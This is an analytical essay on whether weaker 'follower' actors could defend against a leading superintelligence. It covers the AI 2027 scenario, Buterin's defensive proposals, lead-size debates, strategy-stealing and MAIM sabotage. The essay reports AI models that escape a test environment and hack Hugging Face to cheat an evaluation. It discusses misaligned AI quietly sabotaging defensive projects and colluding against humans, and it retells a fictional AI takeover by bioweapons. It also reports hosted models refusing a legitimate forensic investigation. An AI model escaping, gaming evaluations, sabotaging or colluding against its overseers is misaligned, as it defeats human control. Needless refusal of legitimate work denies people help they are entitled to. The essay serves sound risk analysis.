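In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one ending, the United States slows down at a critical moment to make sure people can follow the leading AI's reasoning.

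In the other ending, the race continues. Companies and governments come to trust misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. One of these systems, Consensus-1, ends up in control. In 2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Here an AI system takes control instead of the country or company that built it, but it still has to overcome everyone else's defences.

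Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the scenario fails to account for improvements in those defences. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) points out that even the pessimistic ending includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the world's strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He accepts that many of his proposals would be unrealistic at today's pace, and calls his arguments speculative.

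Software comes closest to having a ceiling. Buterin expects developers eventually to run AI bug-finders on every program before release, leaving attackers nothing to find. Defenders need the tools too, because an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug-finder would find plenty of flaws. He thinks some flaws will persist where people can't specify exactly what a program should do, or where nobody wants to pay for security, but he doesn't expect either problem in the systems that keep people alive.

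That may be too hopeful, because hospitals and power companies sometimes depend on old software that nobody maintains. Buterin's evidence includes a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey by an AI research tool. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario depicts. But those copies belong to the leader, and a follower would have to secure its systems with weaker AI. Project Glasswing also showed that people can find flaws much faster than they repair them.

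Buterin relies on broad defences against biological weapons, like those described earlier. He guesses that cleaner air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, so even measles, which typically infects 12 to 18 people per case in a population without immunity, would struggle to spread.

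The 18-fold figure assumes that the measures reach everyone. If they cover only the places where 80% of transmission happens, total transmission falls about fourfold. A disease that would otherwise infect 15 people per case would still infect 3.7, although one that would otherwise infect three would die out.

Buterin also wants continuous genetic testing of the environment, which could detect a new virus before people fall ill. He admits that a biological war would remain extremely dangerous, and that these measures don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). He aims only for enough protection that an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partial failure.

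Buterin's answer to manipulation depends more on keeping the gap small. He wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of deception. A "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" would then help a person facing a super-persuader. In the formula, this means *k* is only a little above 1. A follower with a tenth of the leader's ability would have no such analyser, unless detecting manipulation were far easier than manipulating people.

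Detecting some kinds of deception probably requires only a fixed level of skill. Buterin cites a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone, and similar tools could recognise false links and familiar scams. A new, carefully tailored argument would be harder to judge. Buterin concedes that equipping the whole population quickly would be very difficult, but thinks protecting the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough.

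Defenders may also fail to build defenses they are capable of building. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on a repost of Buterin's essay before reading it, asked anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead two questions: where could he find an AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by AI, and why had nobody built one beforehand?

### How long a lead has to be

Replying to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare against any particular attack, including biological weapons. But he thought a six-month lead would probably be too much for the defenders to overcome. The stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed, or find a way to sabotage their preparations.

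He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one of them would need trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making it trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

Tom Davidson of Forethought replied in the same discussion that a six-month lag seemed manageable, because both defence and takeover would require years of physical construction. His argument works if the attack takes long enough to prepare. For example, if the follower gets the necessary ability six months after the leader and needs 24 months to install its defences, they will be ready 30 months after the leader got the ability. That is soon enough to meet a robot army that takes 36 months to build, but far too late to stop a cyberattack that takes one month to prepare.

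The lag matters much less for defences such as air filters, which a government can install without waiting for advanced AI.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, also disputes the idea that people will take decades to adopt advanced AI. Fast adoption would help followers install their defences, but it would also put the leader's AI into governments and armed forces sooner, which is how the AI systems in *AI 2027* gain much of their power.

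Kokotajlo's concern about modest leads goes back to an earlier debate. Many people expected AI to develop gradually across many projects. They argued that no project would gain a decisive advantage, because others would be only slightly less powerful and could form coalitions against it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a leader could still pull far enough ahead to gain one.

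He thought a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough to conquer rivals during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI made progress ten to 100 times faster, he reasoned, a lead of three years or even four months might be enough. Companies already have leads that long, and he thought one might keep its lead for several years.

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival discovers ten a year, which gives the leader a three-year lead. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival discovers 100 a year and catches up in less than four months. The lead needed for conquest also falls tenfold, from 30 years to three, so the leader still has only a tenth of what it needs. The leader would need 300 secret ideas to keep a three-year lead.

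A leader that makes most of its discoveries itself can keep adding to its secrets, so its lead in time stays constant. If 90% of its new ideas come from public research, everyone speeds up together and the lead in time becomes much shorter. Secrecy and the share of the leader's progress that comes from its own AI therefore matter more, as in the earlier section on automated AI research.

The correction weakened Kokotajlo's case without refuting it. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also imagined that a company might take over its own government without fighting it, through lobbying, activism and some illegal methods, which secure software and clean air would do little to prevent.

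Christiano, the AI researcher whom the sceptics often cited, accepted that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, but doubted that a smaller organisation such as a company could. The 30-year figure is a judgement about history. A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on a lead in ideas instead of a lead in time. If so, faster progress would not make secret ideas less useful to the leader. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better way to model the problem.

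### Factories, armies and money

A follower with perfectly secure computers could still lose a war. In Kokotajlo's example, France might protect its power grid and networks from superintelligent hackers but would then face an army of robots and drones from the factories of both the United States and China.

There is no obvious point in this contest at which more capability stops helping. Suppose one defensive drone can stop five attacking drones. If the leader builds 1,000 attacking drones and the follower builds 100 defensive ones, 500 get through. If better factories let both sides double production, 1,000 get through. To stop them all, the follower would need to build at least a fifth as many drones as the leader, however good its designs were.

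Coalitions could help followers because they can combine their production. Two followers, each with a tenth of the leader's output, would together have a fifth, which is just enough in the example. Combining resources is less useful for improving a model unless the followers can train it jointly. The leader may also find allies.

Buterin recognises that his proposals fail if one AI controls the police and armed forces everywhere, so he wants local authorities to run their own security with technology they can inspect. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, doubted that American police forces with their own AI could resist a national military. He thought the government might use several companies' systems in the military, but worried that all of them could be misaligned.

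The leader might not need to attack followers to gain decisive control. As in Sytsma's economic model, it could become rich enough to outbid them for chips, land and political support. Heim, and thezvi in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, both expect that once AI can do most or all labour, a country's economic power will depend largely on how much inference it can run. Defensive AI can prevent theft and sabotage, but it can't stop a richer leader from expanding legally.

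It is unclear how much richer a leader has to be. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested half of the world economy as an upper limit, because an actor that controlled more than that could probably win by ordinary military force, even without unusual skill at persuasion or hacking. This would not apply if the remaining countries had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

### Copying the leader's strategy

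A follower that can't predict the leader's actions might still be able to copy them. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers a world that humans share with misaligned AI. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount. If the AI builds factories or accumulates money, people with trustworthy AI of their own can do the same.

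The name comes from game theory. In some symmetric games, the first player can use any winning strategy available to the second, so the second player can't have a guaranteed win.

The assumption offers a follower less protection against a leader than it may seem to, because it compares groups of similar size. A follower with a tenth of the leader's resources might keep about a tenth of the influence, but only if nobody can take its resources by force and it copies the leader's strategy in time. If that strategy is to disable rivals' computers, the rivals can't copy it once their computers have stopped working.

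Christiano recognised that the assumption could fail even between equals. Many people care less about the distant future than an AI might, so they would spend resources that the AI would save. This could give the AI a one-time advantage. Some people might also hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because they thought it was a good idea at the time.

The researcher Wei Dai also objected that humans may not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that defers to its user's mistakes would then do worse than one that pursues its own goals without such limits. Christiano replied that the user wouldn't have to choose the details and could instead ask the AI to acquire resources and influence while keeping the user in control. This answers Dai's objection only if the user can trust the AI to do so and can tell when it has stopped.

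### Whether the follower can trust its own AI

Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Buterin is about this trust. In the ending where AI takes control, nobody learns to make advanced AI loyal to anyone, so the defensive AI that Buterin wants doesn't exist. Kokotajlo doubted that American officials would find a substitute. DeepCent might have an analyser good enough to check OpenBrain's claims, but DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, and American officials would have no reason to trust a Chinese system.

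Kokotajlo also expected few independent rivals to remain by then. He imagined the leading companies buying, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that almost all new technology came from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AI. But he didn't think the scenario had spelled this out. Buterin's complaint that the scenario neglects everyone else's defences is therefore a fair criticism of the text, even if Kokotajlo's explanation is plausible.

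More companies wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Another commenter, abramdemski, pointed out that even hundreds of developers would probably train their models with similar methods and data, so their systems could share the same faults. A misaligned AI that helped design defences could do poor work on the few defences that would stop it.

Davidson thought people might notice if an AI sabotaged defensive work by leaving out good projects. They could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts make a separate list. If the experts found a good idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and developers could train the AI not to do it again. Kokotajlo expected the evidence to be too ambiguous. The AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the crucial ones, and its developers would struggle to agree on whether it was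 hostile or merely had different priorities.

He accepted Finnveden's point that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI and wanted stronger defences would have a better chance. But he expected the company's leaders to trust the AI and worry more about terrorists and China.

They also disagreed about what several misaligned systems would do. Finnveden expected them to cooperate against humans and divide the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them might betray the others for a reward, which humans could promise through courts and contracts. Finnveden supported such offers but doubted that humans would offer enough. He added that once AIs reached some level of ability, people might no longer be able to judge which one was telling the truth.

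Nobody can test these predictions on current systems, because no existing AI is as capable as those in the scenario. But the follower's level of ability isn't enough to establish its safety, because an AI that could defend a country adds nothing to that country's defence if it works for somebody else.

Even a follower with a trustworthy model may depend on the leader for access to it. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A foreign defender that had built its security around those models would have needed a replacement immediately.

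### The Hugging Face investigation

A real attack the following month showed why a defender might want its own model. Intruders broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American model-sharing company. OpenAI later said its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test environment. According to Fortune (2026), these included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that intruders uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. They stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion.

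To find out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, including decoys. It first tried leading models through their developers' online services. The models' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused much of the work.

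The company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which it says kept the stolen credentials and attack data in-house. It says AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The investigation gives some support to the idea of a fixed defensive threshold. GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct the attack, although it was about four months behind the leading public models on AISI's hacking tasks and at least one of the attacking models was stronger than those leading models.

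But reconstructing an attack is easier than preventing one. By the time GLM-5.2 had anything to analyse, the intruders had stolen credentials and reached internal data. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes a Hugging Face manager who told CNBC that the company contained the attack "very quickly using this model". The written statement is more cautious, crediting GLM-5.2 with the forensic analysis but not with expelling the intruders.

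The attackers' aims also make this a poor test of whether defensive AI can stop a leader from gaining decisive control. According to OpenAI, its models were looking for information that would help them cheat in an evaluation. They weren't trying to disable Hugging Face or stop it from responding. A leader seeking control might also have attacked the investigators' computers, or attacked many companies at once.

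The benefit of GLM-5.2 is uncertain because nobody has published a comparison with what Hugging Face's staff could have done using an older model or conventional tools. Hugging Face has unusual expertise in running open-weight models and a commercial interest in promoting them. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the capabilities they need.

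The refusals were a problem of access, which the leader could solve without releasing its weights. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a programme for trusted users. An analyst quoted there favours giving approved defenders more capable tools instead of removing safeguards for everyone. This could work well for American companies that OpenAI is willing to approve, but it offers much less to a government that fears OpenAI or the United States.

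### Stopping the leader through sabotage

A follower that can't withstand a superintelligence could try to prevent its rival from building one. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls its version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might interfere with a training run, cut power to a data centre or, in the extreme case, bomb it. The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter countries from making such a bid.

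Sabotage could require only a fixed level of ability. A missile that can destroy a data centre today can do so whether the model inside is one year ahead or three. The follower needs to find and damage a limited number of large sites, rather than secure every computer or filter the air in every building.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, whereas sabotage has to happen before the leader gains a decisive advantage. The follower must therefore know how close the leader is. If the last stage of progress came from better algorithms on existing chips, satellites might detect little. A government that waited for clear evidence could be too late, but acting on a false alarm might start a war with a nuclear power.

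A successful attack may only delay the leader. If it delayed a project by three months, the follower would have to repeat it every three months to keep the leader from advancing. The leader could keep copies of its model and research elsewhere, spread its chips over more sites and defend them better. The follower's ability to do damage would then have to grow just to keep the threat credible, as with nuclear arsenals.

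Strong cyber defence would also make MAIM harder. If Buterin is right that AI will eventually remove the flaws in critical software, leaders can use AI to protect their data centres, leaving followers fewer ways to sabotage a training run quietly. Followers would have to rely on spies inside the project or on physical attacks, which carry a greater risk of escalation. A follower would have less need for sabotage then, but it could still worry about the leader's factories and drones.

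It is also unclear which projects should provoke an attack. If economic power depends on how much inference a country can run, as thezvi argues, a rival could gain a dominant position by building ordinary commercial data centres, with no single training run that would trigger an attack. thezvi also considers competition a likely reason for states to risk losing control of their AI. The threat of sabotage might restrain them, or it might make them move faster and more secretly.

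An agreement to slow down could give followers more time without requiring anyone to attack. Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware, partly because the technology that makes chips secure could also help inspectors verify compliance. Kokotajlo also wants international coordination, and he agreed with Buterin that opposing open-weight models becomes riskier if followers are an important check on the leader.

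*AI 2040*, a July 2026 essay by Kokotajlo and five co-authors, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, require more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the essay envisages the United States and China being very open with each other about their AI research.

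A delay would help most where a fixed level of defence is enough, because followers could use the extra years to install it. Where the defence required keeps rising with the leader's ability, as in the drone example, the plan would also have to reduce the leader's advantage. A follower that still had only a tenth of the leader's production in 2040 would be just as exposed as in 2030.
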